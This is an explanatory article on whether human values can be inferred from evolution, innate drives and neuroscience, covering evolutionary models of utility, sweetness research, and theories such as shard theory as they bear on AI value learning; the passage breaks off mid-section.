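# Can human values be inferred from human biology, and can human preferences serve as an objective function?

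## What would it mean to infer values from how people are built?

Human values are the things that people care about and would give as reasons for what they do, such as a child's safety, fairness or the company of friends. Natural selection shaped the bodies and brains of the people who hold them. Some researchers in evolutionary psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) therefore argue that we can work out what people value by studying how they came to be the way they are. AI researchers are interested because a machine that acts on people's behalf must have some account of what those people want.

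Whether anyone can infer human values from biology, with or without evidence from behaviour, is a separate question from whether those values form a function that a machine could maximise. A complete science of human motivation might reveal a jumble of drives that no single function represents. It's also possible that a person's preferences fit an equation that nobody could work out from biology.

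### Terms

An organism's fitness is its expected success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised fitness in ancestral environments. If the environment changes, an adaptation can persist even though it no longer serves fitness, which biologists call mismatch. *Adaptation Executors*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky and Grognor for AI safety researchers, illustrates this with taste. If taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful.

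A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, either stated or shown by what they choose. Values are what the person cares about and would give as reasons. Philosophers and economists dispute how far values reduce to preferences. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) borrows an example from negotiation theory that shows why the difference matters. One friend likes spicy food and wants to eat at an Indian restaurant, while the other likes noodles and wants to eat at an Italian one. A Thai restaurant would suit them both, but someone who knew only how each friend ranked Indian against Italian food would have no reason to suggest it.

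A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. If a person ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1 or 30, 5 and 0, as long as the choice involves no risk. Preferences have a utility function only if they meet certain consistency conditions, which human preferences often violate. An objective function is one that a decision-maker sets out to maximise or that designers build a machine to maximise. An economist can fit a utility function to a shopper's purchases without anyone maximising it, whereas an objective function determines what a machine does.

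A reward signal is a signal inside a learning system that strengthens whatever behaviour or thought preceded it. An innate drive is a source of reward or aversion, such as sweetness or pain, that comes from the genes rather than from learning. Value learning means having a machine learn from evidence what people value, instead of specifying those values by hand.

### Four senses of "the values in human design"

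Someone who proposes to read values off human design could have any of four things in mind, and each calls for different evidence.

| Sense | What it consists of | What a researcher would study |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favoured | Outcomes that raised fitness in ancestral environments | Ancestral conditions and the effects of traits on reproduction |
| Innate drives | Rewards and aversions that genes build into the nervous system | Genes, newborns, brain circuits |
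| Learned wants | What a particular person comes to want through experience | Choices, habits, statements |
| Endorsed values | What the same person would stand by on reflection | Reasons, regrets, deliberation |

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, explains why what selection favoured and what genes build should differ. An organism cannot observe the effect of its actions on its lifetime fitness, so it cannot learn to maximise fitness directly. It can learn from signals that it does observe, such as hunger and tissue damage. Sotala takes a formal version of this from the computer scientist Satinder Singh and colleagues. Suppose that an agent with reward function *r* lives in an environment *e* and produces a life history *h*, and that a fitness function *F* scores the history. The optimal reward function *r\** is the one that gives the highest fitness on average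 over the distribution *E* of environments in which such agents live:

*r\** = argmax over *r* of the expected value of *F*(*h*(*r*, *e*)), with *e* drawn from *E*

Selection should favour reward functions close to *r\**. The agent learns only from *r* and never computes *F*. Because the average covers a particular set of environments, the best available reward function for that set can do badly elsewhere.

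Learned wants arise from innate drives through experience. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from reward, distinguishes the reward in a situation from the situation's value, which is the future reward an agent can expect starting from there. A bakery window gives no sweetness, but a child who has eaten cake from that bakery will tug a parent towards it. Sotala provisionally defines human values as concepts that group together situations in which a person has received rewards, and that the person then values for their own sake. If that is right, two people with identical drives and different histories will end up with different values, so knowing their drives is not enough to infer what each of them values.

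People can have real wants that conflict with the values they endorse. Sotala cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of an addict who desires a drug and also desires not to desire it. A utility function fitted to the addict's choices would include the first desire and omit the second. Sotala adds a milder case from developmental psychology. Experimenters show three-year-olds a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and tell them they will get the treats from the tray they do not point at. The children often point at the larger pile even though they understand the rule, but it would be odd to conclude from this that they prefer fewer treats.

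### The example of sweetness

The taste for sugar illustrates all four senses. Foragers used a lot of energy, their food supply was uncertain, and energy-dense foods were scarce. Ahlstrom and Tomiyama (2016) infer that these conditions probably led people to evolve preferences for foods high in fat, sugar and calories, along with the capacity to store the surplus as body fat. Being able to taste sweetness also saved foragers work, according to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, because they could judge a plant's calorie content with a quick taste before gathering and processing it. On this account, selection favoured finding calories. The account is a reconstruction of the past, so nobody can test it as directly as a claim about living people.

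The innate drive is easier to observe. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy* (2025), a review of feeding research, reports that newborns make more of the facial expressions associated with liking, such as lip smacking, in response to a sucrose solution than to water or a bitter solution. Sucrose also activates the body's own opioid system, so effectively that clinicians give infants a 24% solution to reduce pain during immunisations. Genes produce this response to the taste of sugar, which was a good sign of calories in ancestral environments. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* (Čad, Appleton and colleagues, 2026) describes non-nutritive sweeteners as providing sweetness with little or no energy. These sweeteners therefore satisfy the drive while supplying almost none of the calories for which selection favoured it.

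Even this drive varies from person to person. In *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, Armitage, Iatridi and colleagues (2025) analysed the ratings that 1,435 British and Finnish twins gave to a 20% sugar solution. They classed 42% of the British twins and 24% of the Finnish twins as disliking sweetness, though the British twins were much older on average, and a single solution of that strength sorts people imperfectly. Genetic differences accounted for 30 to 48% of the variation in liking, and the rest came from measurement error and influences that twins in the same family did not share. These percentages apply to differences between people, so they do not measure how much of the liking for sweetness that most newborns show is genetic.

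Adults want cake, although no forager ever ate one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains how such desires arise in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. He describes a taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to circuitry that reinforces behaviour, making a person want more foods like the one just eaten. Taste buds evolved because they repeatedly helped our ancestors reproduce, but in a rich country they can have the opposite effect: a person craves chocolate, plans how to get it, gains weight, and has fewer dates and fewer children. The essay's title, adapted from a phrase by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, means that organisms carry out the adaptations they inherited and do not calculate what would spread their genes.

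A person who likes sweet food may wish to want less of it. Yudkowsky writes that he likes the taste of chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and that he would accept a change either to the chocolate or to his own biochemistry. It is hard to want less through diet alone. In *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (2026), Čad, Mars and colleagues supplied 180 Dutch adults with about half of their daily energy needs for six months. Sweet items made up 7%, 35% or 80% of the food and drink provided, depending on the group. The groups did not differ in how their liking for sweetness changed, and after the trial participants drifted back to their earlier intake of sweet food. Some caution is needed because Marion Nestle (2026), in *Industry-funded study of the week*, lists the trial among studies that the food industry paid for. But *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity* (2026) cites a wider review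 of trials and cohort studies that also found no consistent evidence that eating sweet food increases the general liking for it. The trial suggests that a liking can persist when a person's diet changes, though it is weak evidence of what a determined person could do, since the participants had not set out to change their tastes.

The choice among the four senses would change what a helpful machine did about the cake. If it served what selection favoured, it would care about diet only so far as diet affected how many descendants and other kin survived. If it served the innate drive, an artificially sweetened cake would be as good as a sugared one, and a drop of syrup on the tongue might be enough. If it served the learned want, it would hand over the cake. If it served the endorsed value, it might keep cake out of the house or find a less harmful recipe.

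### Why look to biology at all

Asking people what they value is an unreliable way to find out, because people often misjudge the reasons for their own choices. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recounts an experiment in which subjects picked the photograph they preferred. The researchers then laid the photographs face down and handed over the chosen one, but sometimes they secretly substituted one that the subject had rejected. In experiments of this kind, many subjects do not notice the switch and go on to explain a choice they never made. Hibbard suggests that a person's values may come from combinations of factors, with no strong motive for choosing among them.

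Writing values down by hand is difficult for a different reason, which Sarma and Hay illustrate with a household robot that cooks. The robot correctly infers that the family cat would be nutritious and serves it for dinner, because its designers never specified what the cat means to its owners. A rule against cooking pets would cover that case but not a farm where some animals are both companions and food, and the number of such cases has no obvious limit. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), attribute the problem to values themselves, which contain countless preferences mixed with desires that people have never put into words or are not conscious of.

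Value learning is the response to both difficulties. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the AI researcher Nate Soares with the term "value learning problem". It distinguishes identifying which values bear on a decision from estimating how people rank those values. The ranking can be estimated from decisions, texts or conversations. Hibbard compares the approach to machine translation, where programs that learned statistically from large samples of human language did better than programs built on hand-written rules. He also sees the approach as circular, because learning human values requires a powerful AI system, and making such a system ethical requires knowledge of human values.

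Most work on value learning infers values from behaviour. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that people care about much more than they can ever show through their actions, so a machine has to predict the rest. Behaviour is also ambiguous, since the same act can come from different goals, so a learner needs some starting assumptions. Sarma and Hay propose basing these on emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. They argue that a machine with more accurate starting assumptions about human values could learn from fewer examples and would be less likely to do harm while it learned. These emotional systems are attractive because most people have them and scientists can study them without relying on what people say about their own motives. De Font-Reaulx instead argues that human values have a rational structure, so a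 machine could infer some of a person's values from others without a theory of how evolution produced them.

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (2025), Roger Dearnaley proposes that biology should define the target of value learning, not just provide a first guess at it. He defines human values as people's evolved adaptations concerning which outcomes they prefer. He argues that a scientific theory of this kind would explain why people value what they do and predict when they are likely to be mistaken, for instance in environments unlike those in which they evolved. He concedes that evolutionary psychology is immature and that much of it consists of plausible hypotheses that are easier to propose than to test.

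He also recognizes that sugar is a problem for the definition. He imagines AI systems asking whether they should respect people's existing taste for sugar and fat, the values people would have if evolution had fitted them to their current environment, or some compromise, or whether they should develop better appetite-suppressing drugs. He says evolutionary psychology does not really answer this. He observes that most people like sugar and fat but also do not want to die, and generally welcome warning labels and other nudges when the stakes are high. So where an adaptation has become harmful and has no easy fix, he would have the machines discuss with people what those people would want if they knew more and thought faster. His definition in terms of adaptations does not answer that question, which is about endorsed values.

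## Did natural selection give people a utility function?

Economists usually take people's preferences as given and study what follows from them. A few have tried to derive preferences from natural selection. They use "utility function" in a stronger sense than the one introduced above. The function is a set of numbers that describes a person's choices, and it is also something in the nervous system that produces those choices. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, call this substantive utility and suggest more tentatively that it takes the form of pleasure. If people inherited such a function, someone who knew what raised fitness in ancestral environments might be able to reconstruct it.

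### Selection as a principal

The models borrow from the principal-agent problem in economics. The owner of a firm (the principal) wants profit, but the manager (the agent) knows more than she does about the daily business and his own effort. She sees only the profits, which depend partly on luck, so she writes a contract that gives him a reason to pursue them. In the evolutionary version, which the game theorist Ken Binmore proposed in 1994, natural selection takes the owner's place, the individual takes the manager's, and the utility function takes the contract's.

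The idea of natural selection giving people a utility function is a metaphor for a process without a designer. People inherit different utility functions and therefore make different choices, and the function whose carriers have the highest expected fitness spreads through the population. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, Robson and Samuelson (2011) say they do not believe evolution literally solves a maximisation problem. Economists solve one because the solution approximates where the process would end up if mutation supplied enough variety.

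Selection could in principle have produced fixed behaviours instead of utilities. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that utilities do better when circumstances are new or complicated. Robson and Robalino illustrate this with a forager who divides her time among several foods and decides where to look for each. Her expected number of offspring depends on how much of each food she gets. If the best places to look stayed the same for long enough, selection could favour people who went to those places and spent the right share of their time on each food. In the example, these places change too quickly for that, but the forager can see where food is plentiful. She cannot see the long-run benefits of a balanced diet, which show up only over many lives. If she inherits a utility function that weights foods by their effect on reproduction, she can combine what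 worked for her ancestors with what she observes.

Counting the instructions needed illustrates Robson's point about complexity. Specifying the right choice for every pair among *N* options takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 instructions, whereas a utility function takes only *N* numbers and a way of comparing them. For 100 options, that is 4,950 instructions compared with 100 numbers.

### Why people want food and not just descendants

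Natural selection favours reproduction, but it did not give people a utility function that counts only offspring. One reason is that nobody has enough children to learn from experience which choices lead to more of them. Robson and Robalino give an example. Option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, and option B reverses these probabilities. An individual tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more, or picks at random if they tied. She ends up with A only two-thirds of the time. Selection can instead produce an inborn liking for A, which in effect draws on the experience of many ancestors. An individual born with this liking always chooses A and averages 1.67 offspring, compared with 1.56 for the one who experiments.

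People also have a poor understanding of what causes what. In *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006), a person can accept or decline an opportunity, such as food that is dangerous to reach. She survives to reproduce with probability *p* if she accepts and *q* if she declines, so she should accept whenever *p* is greater than *q*. However, she has only rough evidence about *p* and *q*, and she interprets all her evidence by the same rule even though some of it is more reliable. Let reproducing have a utility of 1 and let eating itself have a utility of *y*. She then accepts whenever

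*y* + (her estimate of *p* − *q*) > 0

If her estimates were perfect, the best value of *y* would be zero, and she would eat only because eating helped her reproduce. If she always underestimated *p* − *q* by 0.1, the best value would be 0.1, because her taste for food would make up for her mistaken belief about it.

The utility of an activity therefore reflects only the part of its contribution to fitness that people fail to see for themselves. Samuelson and Swinkels observe that people who enjoy sex and know that courtship leads to it don't need to enjoy courtship for its own sake. So a researcher who ranked activities by their importance to ancestral reproduction would get a different ranking from people's own.

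Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, work out how strong an inherited liking or aversion should be. In their simplest example, the best utility function is

*U* = *f* − [*w*/(1 − *w*)] × (*x* − *s*)²

Here *x* is what the person does, *f* is the resulting fitness, *s* is the action that ancestral experience favours, and *w* is the share of the weight that this experience deserves, with the rest going to the person's own evidence. Suppose that ancestral experience favours staying 100 metres from a bear, a hiker's own evidence favours 20 metres, and *w* is 0.8. The best distance given both is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84 metres. If the hiker cared only about fitness, she would act on her own evidence and stop at 20 metres, but she would stop at 84 if she also felt uneasy at any distance other than 100 metres, as strongly as the formula requires.

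Rayo and Robson use this to explain why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers. Rayo and Robson judge rivers to be the greater danger overall because hikers cross so many of them. But people often have a good reason to cross a river and seldom have one to approach a bear, so selection would have left people to judge rivers for themselves. This example is only an anecdote, but they also cite experiments by Michael Cook and Susan Mineka, in which monkeys with no inborn fear of snakes quickly learned to fear them by watching a frightened monkey. Teaching monkeys to fear flowers this way was much harder.

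A concern with status could arise for similar reasons. When two people face the same local conditions, one person's behaviour is evidence to the other about what is worth doing. Rayo and Robson show that selection would then favour a utility function that makes a person do more of something when a neighbour does more of it. This explains why people keep up with their neighbours, but it is less clear that it explains why they want to outrank them.

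Samuelson and Swinkels also derive a form of temptation. Suppose that our ancestors could judge well whether a hunt was too dangerous but judged badly whether they could afford to skip a meal, since even many years of plenty are weak evidence about whether famine will come next year. With a strong liking for meat, they would have gone on hunts they rightly considered too risky, and with a weak one, they might have left available meat uneaten. They would have done best with a moderate liking plus some discomfort at leaving available meat uneaten. A descendant might order the steak in a restaurant and still feel that he would have been happier if he had never gone in. On this account, the same feelings would have raised fitness in the ancestral environment, so the conflict between them does not come from a mismatch between that environment and the modern one. No single number for steak would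 predict both whether he goes looking for it and whether he eats it once it is there.

### Why happiness would depend on a reference point

Robson compares utility to a voltmeter. If someone sets the range too high, the needle barely moves, and if they set it too low, the needle jumps to the top. He imagines an individual who can only register options as high or low and who picks at random when two options fall in the same class. If a fraction *F* of the available options lies below the dividing line, the chance of choosing the worse of two options is

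½*F*² + ½(1 − *F*)²

If 90% of options fall below the line, the chance of error is 41%. It is lowest, at 25%, when the line is at the median, so the best place for the line depends on which options are available. With ten equally likely classes instead of two, the chance of error falls to 5%. As the classes become finer, the individual's choices become almost the same as those of someone with a fixed scale.

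Rayo and Becker (2004), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Mean Reversion in Happiness*, develop a similar idea into a theory of happiness. In their model, a person chooses how much effort to make. Her effort and luck determine her output, which stands for whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, such as food, health, mates and the well-being of relatives. She wants only to be happy. Physiology keeps her happiness between 0 and 1, and she makes small errors when she compares the happiness she would get from different actions.

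These two limits make it wasteful to spread happiness evenly over all possible outcomes. Suppose that output can be anything from 0 to 1,000 and that the person overlooks differences in happiness smaller than 0.01. If happiness rose evenly from 0 to 1 over the whole range, she would overlook an action that produced five extra units, because it would add only 0.005. If happiness instead rose from 0 at an output of 450 to 1 at 550, the same five units would add 0.05 within that band. She could no longer tell 200 from 300, but this would rarely matter if her output were nearly always around 500.

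Rayo and Becker take this to its limit. If the person makes slightly less effort, outputs below the expected level become more likely and outputs above it become less likely. Slacking therefore costs her the most happiness if every output below the expected level gives her 0 and every output above it gives her 1. In mathematical terms, selection favours the function *V* that maximises

∫ *V*(*y*) × [−*g*′(*y* − *m*)] d*y*

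where *y* is output, *m* is expected output at her best effort, and *g* is the probability density of luck. The term in square brackets is negative below *m* and positive above it, so *V* should be as low as possible below *m* and as high as possible above it. Expected output becomes the reference point. The all-or-nothing shape depends on the hard limits at 0 and 1, and the authors say that happiness would vary more smoothly if extreme feelings were costly instead of impossible.

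The reference point then depends on whatever helps to predict output. If good and bad luck persist, the best predictor is the person's own output last year. If everyone has the same luck in a given year, it is what her peers produced. If luck both persists and is partly shared, it is her own output last year plus the average change among her peers. Treating output as income, the same income of 50 can make a person happy or unhappy:

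| What determines the reference point | Circumstances | Reference point | Happiness at an income of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own past income | Earned 40 last year | 40 | 1 |
| Own past income | Earned 51 last year | 51 | 0 |
| Peers' income | Peers average 45 | 45 | 1 |
| Peers' income | Peers average 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Both | Earned 40 last year, while peers' average rose from 50 to 65 | 55 | 0 |
| Both | Earned 49 last year, while peers' average stayed at 65 | 49 | 1 |

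The first two rows show habituation. Someone who earns 40, 50, 51 and 50 in successive years is happy the first time she earns 50 and unhappy the second time. Her chance of a happy year stays the same however rich she becomes. The last two rows show envy fading. Her peers' raise makes her unhappy in the year they get it, but no longer affects her once their incomes have settled at the higher level.

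Rayo and Becker set out to explain habituation and comparison with peers, which psychologists had already documented, so reproducing them supports the model only weakly. Its prediction that envy fades is more distinctive, because a plain dislike of being poorer than one's neighbours would last as long as the gap did. Robson and Robalino argue that utility that adapts in this general way would also explain the Easterlin paradox, in which richer people within a country tend to be happier but long-run economic growth seems to do little for average happiness.

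If the model is roughly right, happiness is a poor measure of what a person prefers. Someone who has got used to a large rise in income may be no happier than before but still very unwilling to give it up.

### Why people might mispredict their own happiness

Psychologists distinguish decision utility, which drives a choice, from experienced utility, which is how the person feels after making it. Robson and Samuelson begin with a study by David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, which found that people who think about moving to California expect to be much happier there, mainly because of the weather, but people who live there are no happier than anyone else.

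Robson and Samuelson keep the limits on the range and precision of utility and add a second decision that depends on how the first turned out. Suppose moving would bring a woman a fitness of about 60 and staying about 40. If she moves, the steep part of her utility function should shift to around 60, because her next choices will have outcomes near that level. If she stays, it should shift to around 40. In a simple version of the model, her average happiness is then the same either way. If she foresaw this, she would have no reason to move, and staying would lose her about 20 units of fitness. Selection therefore favours people who compare 60 with 40 on a single scale when they decide and do not anticipate how their feelings will adjust.

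So it is unclear which utility function natural selection gave people. One function underlies the woman's decision to move, another underlies how she feels a year later, and both have a biological explanation. The model does not specify which of them matters for her welfare.

### Can the argument run backwards?

These models start with a problem that ancestors faced and derive a utility function that would have solved it. To infer what people want today, a researcher has to be confident that no other function would have solved it equally well, but the models suggest that others would have. Before Rayo and Becker add errors of perception to their model, a large family of happiness functions leads people to the same best action, including functions that are almost flat and one that rewards any output above an arbitrary threshold. They arrive at a single function only by assuming those errors.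 Rayo and Robson likewise note that their formula is not unique, because fitness depends on what the person does and an economist can rewrite the function without mentioning fitness. They add that selection acted on choices alone, so it would not have distinguished between functions that led to the same choices.

Utility functions that led to the same behaviour in the ancestral environment can lead to different behaviour now. For example, one woman might want sex without particularly wishing to conceive, while another wants it only as a way of conceiving. Without contraception, the two might have behaved alike and had equally many children, but the first may have none now that contraception is available. Evidence about ancestral behaviour would not show which of them resembles people today.

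Like Yudkowsky's chocolate eater, the people in these models act on what they inherited even when it no longer raises their fitness. Rayo and Robson cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while birth rates fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring to consume more of other things.

The approach has produced a few more specific predictions. Robson describes a model by Alan Rogers that predicts how much people should discount the future. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child a generation from now should count half as much as the same benefit to the parent today. If the population is stable, this implies a discount rate of about 2% a year, which Robson calls plausible. But simple models of this kind also imply that people's preferences should be consistent over time, and often they aren't. For example, someone may prefer a small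 reward now to a larger one later, but prefer the larger one when both are further away. Robson mentions a proposal that these reversals happen because people systematically mistake one-off choices for choices they will face many times.

Robson also predicts that selection should make people more averse to shared risks than to independent ones, even when their own odds are identical. Suppose that each member of a population has either one offspring or four, with equal probability. If their luck is independent, the population grows on average by a factor of 2.5 per generation, or 6.25 over two generations. If they all have the same luck, the population stays the same size in a bad generation and quadruples in a good one, so it grows by a factor of only four over one generation of each. A utility function that depended only on what happened to the person choosing could not represent this greater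 aversion to shared risks.

Robson and Robalino report that laboratory experiments have found such an aversion, even when only the participants in the room shared the risk. The prediction came before the experiments, which makes this better evidence than an explanation of something already known. However, Robalino was also an author of the experiments. The theory is less settled than the example suggests. The difference between the two kinds of risk disappears in a model where births and deaths occur continuously and do not depend on age. It generally returns when they do depend on age, but not always in the same direction.

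These derivations also all assume that selection came close to the best available solution. Robson worries about "just-so" stories, explanations made up to fit a particular fact, and thinks general models are less open to this criticism. But a general model can still describe an optimum that selection never reached. The philosopher Samir Okasha argues that selection does not necessarily tend to optimise fitness, so anyone who claims it has done so in a particular case needs evidence.

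### Do organisms have one utility function?

The philosopher David Spurrett agrees with the economists that selection could favour preferences, by which he means states of the nervous system that represent how valuable different actions are. In *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018), he argues that an animal has to trade off food, water, rest, safety and mating, and that it can do this more efficiently by comparing their values on a common scale. A fixed order of priorities would be cruder, because an animal that always put water before food would pass up a large meal for a sip of water.

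Spurrett says that this argument, taken without qualification, implies that organisms should represent expected utilities comprehensively and consistently, "but none of them do". He gives several reasons. Nervous systems save capacity by registering differences from a shifting baseline, so adding a poor option can make two good ones seem more alike. Similar shortcuts in how the brain represents delays might explain why people reverse their preferences over time. An animal may also decide between foraging and resting before it compares particular foods, and it may flee as soon as a danger passes some threshold, without weighing what it gives up by fleeing.

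Some behaviour involves no comparison between options. Sea slugs eat almost anything, and would eat their own eggs if they did not release a hormone that suppresses eating while they lay them. An economist could describe this by assigning the eggs a low utility, but nothing in the slug represents them as having little value. In larger brains, different systems may evaluate the same option separately and disagree. Spurrett gives the example of an addict who has stopped taking a drug but whose attention still turns to things associated with it.

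Spurrett bases his claim about all organisms on an argument about the resources needed to build and run a nervous system. He supports it with examples, not a survey of species. He says that the argument is not directly about humans and that readers should think of rats and insects. He adds that trained people with computers and financial mathematics can come much closer to economic rationality than an individual acting alone, while settings such as shopping malls exploit people's inconsistencies.

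His objection is still serious for the economists because their own results support it. Rayo and Becker assume that people perceive happiness imperfectly, and they derive a utility function that changes with circumstances. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that people interpret evidence imperfectly, and they derive one that depends on which options are in view. Real nervous systems have both limitations and probably many others, so there is little reason to expect that selection produced a single fixed ranking of everything a person might choose. Spurrett suggests that an omnivore might rank foods in fine detail but switch between eating and other activities by much simpler rules. A biologist who knew how such an animal ranked foods could not use that ranking to predict when it would stop eating and go to sleep.

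## How can genes specify what a person will want?

If natural selection gave people preferences, genes had to carry them from one generation to the next. The economists' models don't explain how this happens. Robson's utility function simply assigns a number to each option, but a nervous system can use that number only if it can recognise the option. Sugar is easy to recognise because receptors on the tongue respond to it. It is much less obvious how genes could assign a number to the respect of one's colleagues.

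### The size of the genome

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each takes one of four forms, or two bits, so the genome holds about 750 megabytes. An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons affect one another. A list with one bit for each synapse would fill 12.5 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the genome. Genes therefore cannot specify the brain's wiring connection by connection.

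Despite this limit, the genome has plenty of room for values. A thousand wants, each described in a thousand characters, would fit into about one megabyte. A short set of instructions can also produce a large structure if cells follow the same rules repeatedly. And genes can rely on the environment, as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby pointed out. A child's brain does not have to inherit a full account of gravity if every child grows up among falling objects. The harder problem is how genes could connect values to the right thoughts.

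### Why genes cannot point to a learned concept

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner set out this problem in 2022 in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. His main example is the fear of death. Someone who fears death must have a concept of death, and Turner thinks people learn such concepts during their lives. The learning happens in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, whose connections he believes start out largely random. The neurons that come to represent death therefore differ from person to person, and even the broad area that handles language varies. A person's genes are in place before this learning begins, so they cannot specify how to wire those particular neurons to a circuit that produces fear. If genes make people afraid of death, they must do it less directly.

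Turner compares genes to engineers who want to build a machine that values trees. The engineers plan to give it a utility function that counts the trees in its model of the world. Before training, the machine has no concept of a tree, and nobody can predict which parts of the network will encode that concept, so the engineers cannot write the counting program in advance. They do shape the finished network by choosing the training method and the data, and Turner accepts that genes shape the adult brain in the same indirect way.

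He applies the argument to thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner and whether someone else has higher status. In each case, he concludes that genes cannot build a circuit that detects the thought and rewards or punishes it. But genes can build circuits that respond to sensations, because the nerves from the eyes and tongue arrive at predictable places. For instance, a circuit connected to the retina could trigger a reward in response to the rough shape of a cute face.

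The argument would fail if concepts formed in similar places in everyone. The brain might first learn to detect edges, then shapes and then people, each in a predictable position relative to the last. Genes could wire a circuit to the place where the concept of a person usually forms. Turner replies that the brains of people who are blind from birth organise themselves very differently, so the circuit would connect to the wrong place in their brains. If blind people care about others anyway, the circuit either doesn't exist or isn't what makes people care. This is evidence against one kind of detector, and he grants that natural selection might have produced another.

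Turner first put the chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events at 4%, then raised it to 8% after talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. He lowered it to 3% after reading about Daniel Lehrman, who in the 1950s criticised the idea that chicks peck by instinct. Lehrman cited research that traced the pecking to movements the chick had developed inside the egg. These percentages are personal judgements, and Lehrman's example only weakly supports the last change, since a behaviour can develop in stages and still depend on genes at each stage.

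One reader of Turner's post objected that evolution built circuits for fear and hunger long before it built the cortex. On this view, the cortex learns partly by predicting signals from the body, so its concepts are tied to the older circuits from the start. For example, merely thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the chemical changes of fear. Turner replied that he expected some of this to happen but knew of no evidence that it gave genes meaningful access to abstract concepts.

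### Shard theory and the salt-starved rats

Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, developed shard theory, an account of motivation that fits this constraint. In this theory, genes supply fairly simple reward circuits, and years of learning from these rewards leave a person with many separate tendencies, or shards, each active in particular situations. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, Pope compared part of this process to training a dog. If the owner always makes a certain sound before giving a treat, the sound becomes rewarding in itself.

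But past rewards cannot explain everything. Pope described an experiment in which researchers sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths. The rats hated it and avoided the sprayer. The researchers then injected them with a compound that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation, and the rats immediately went to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it, even though nothing in their lives had rewarded them for seeking salt.

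Pope's explanation is that genes give rats a circuit that learns to predict the taste of salt. This circuit had learned that the sprayer came before the taste. When the body seemed to be short of salt, another innate circuit made whatever the rat associated with salt attractive. Genes could therefore make a rat want a device that none of its ancestors had seen.

### An innate system that trains a learning system

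Pope credits this explanation to Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, who has developed the idea into a theory of the whole brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. He thinks it produces nothing useful until it learns from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, which genes build to work from birth. It controls innate reactions and sends rewards and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

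Byrnes says this is not a blank-slate theory, because genes specify how the learning subsystem learns, how quickly, and how its regions connect on a large scale. The steering subsystem, in turn, is not completely fixed. In mice, for example, a hypothalamic circuit makes an animal more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. Byrnes classes this as a single adjustable setting, which is quite different from learning what a colleague is.

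The steering subsystem needs its own senses because it cannot rely on concepts that the cortex has yet to learn. A dark shape that expands in the upper part of a mouse's field of view is often a bird about to strike. A circuit in the mouse's brainstem detects such shapes and connects directly to another circuit that makes the mouse run. Detectors like this are crude. A spider detector would also respond to centipedes and would miss a venomous spider that sat still.

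Learned predictors connect the two subsystems. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes illustrates them with the fear of spiders. When a spider skitters past, a brainstem circuit detects the movement and makes the person jittery. A predictor, probably in the striatum or amygdala, receives many signals from the cortex and learns which ones tend to come just before the jitters. Connections that help it predict the jitters grow stronger, and the others weaken. Eventually the word "spider" or the thought of a certain corner of the basement is enough to activate the predictor, and its output can set off the jitters by itself.

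This is how Byrnes avoids Turner's problem. Genes only have to specify what the predictor predicts and where its output goes. They do not have to specify which neurons will represent spiders, because the predictor finds those neurons by trial and error.

The predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when the spider appears, the predictor might associate the singer with fear. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing the person's attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and by letting the predictor learn only while the person is attending to what they see.

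In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes applies the same idea to goslings, which follow whatever suitable object they see between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. This is usually their mother, but it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes that a crude visual detector responds to anything roughly mother-like during these hours and trains a predictor to recognise it. The predictor then stops learning, and the gosling finds it rewarding to be near whatever the predictor recognises. Genes would make a gosling want its own mother without specifying what she looks like. Byrnes calls this plausible but says he has not read enough of the research on imprinting to know whether it is correct.

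### Shame in front of an admired colleague

Adam Marblestone, who proposed in 2016 that evolution had built many specialised training signals into the brain, discusses the theory in an essay for the magazine Asterisk. He imagines making a mistake in front of a scientist whose work he admires. He would feel ashamed, largely, he thinks, because the steering subsystem would produce a negative reward. But that subsystem has no concept of a scientist, admiration or a mistake.

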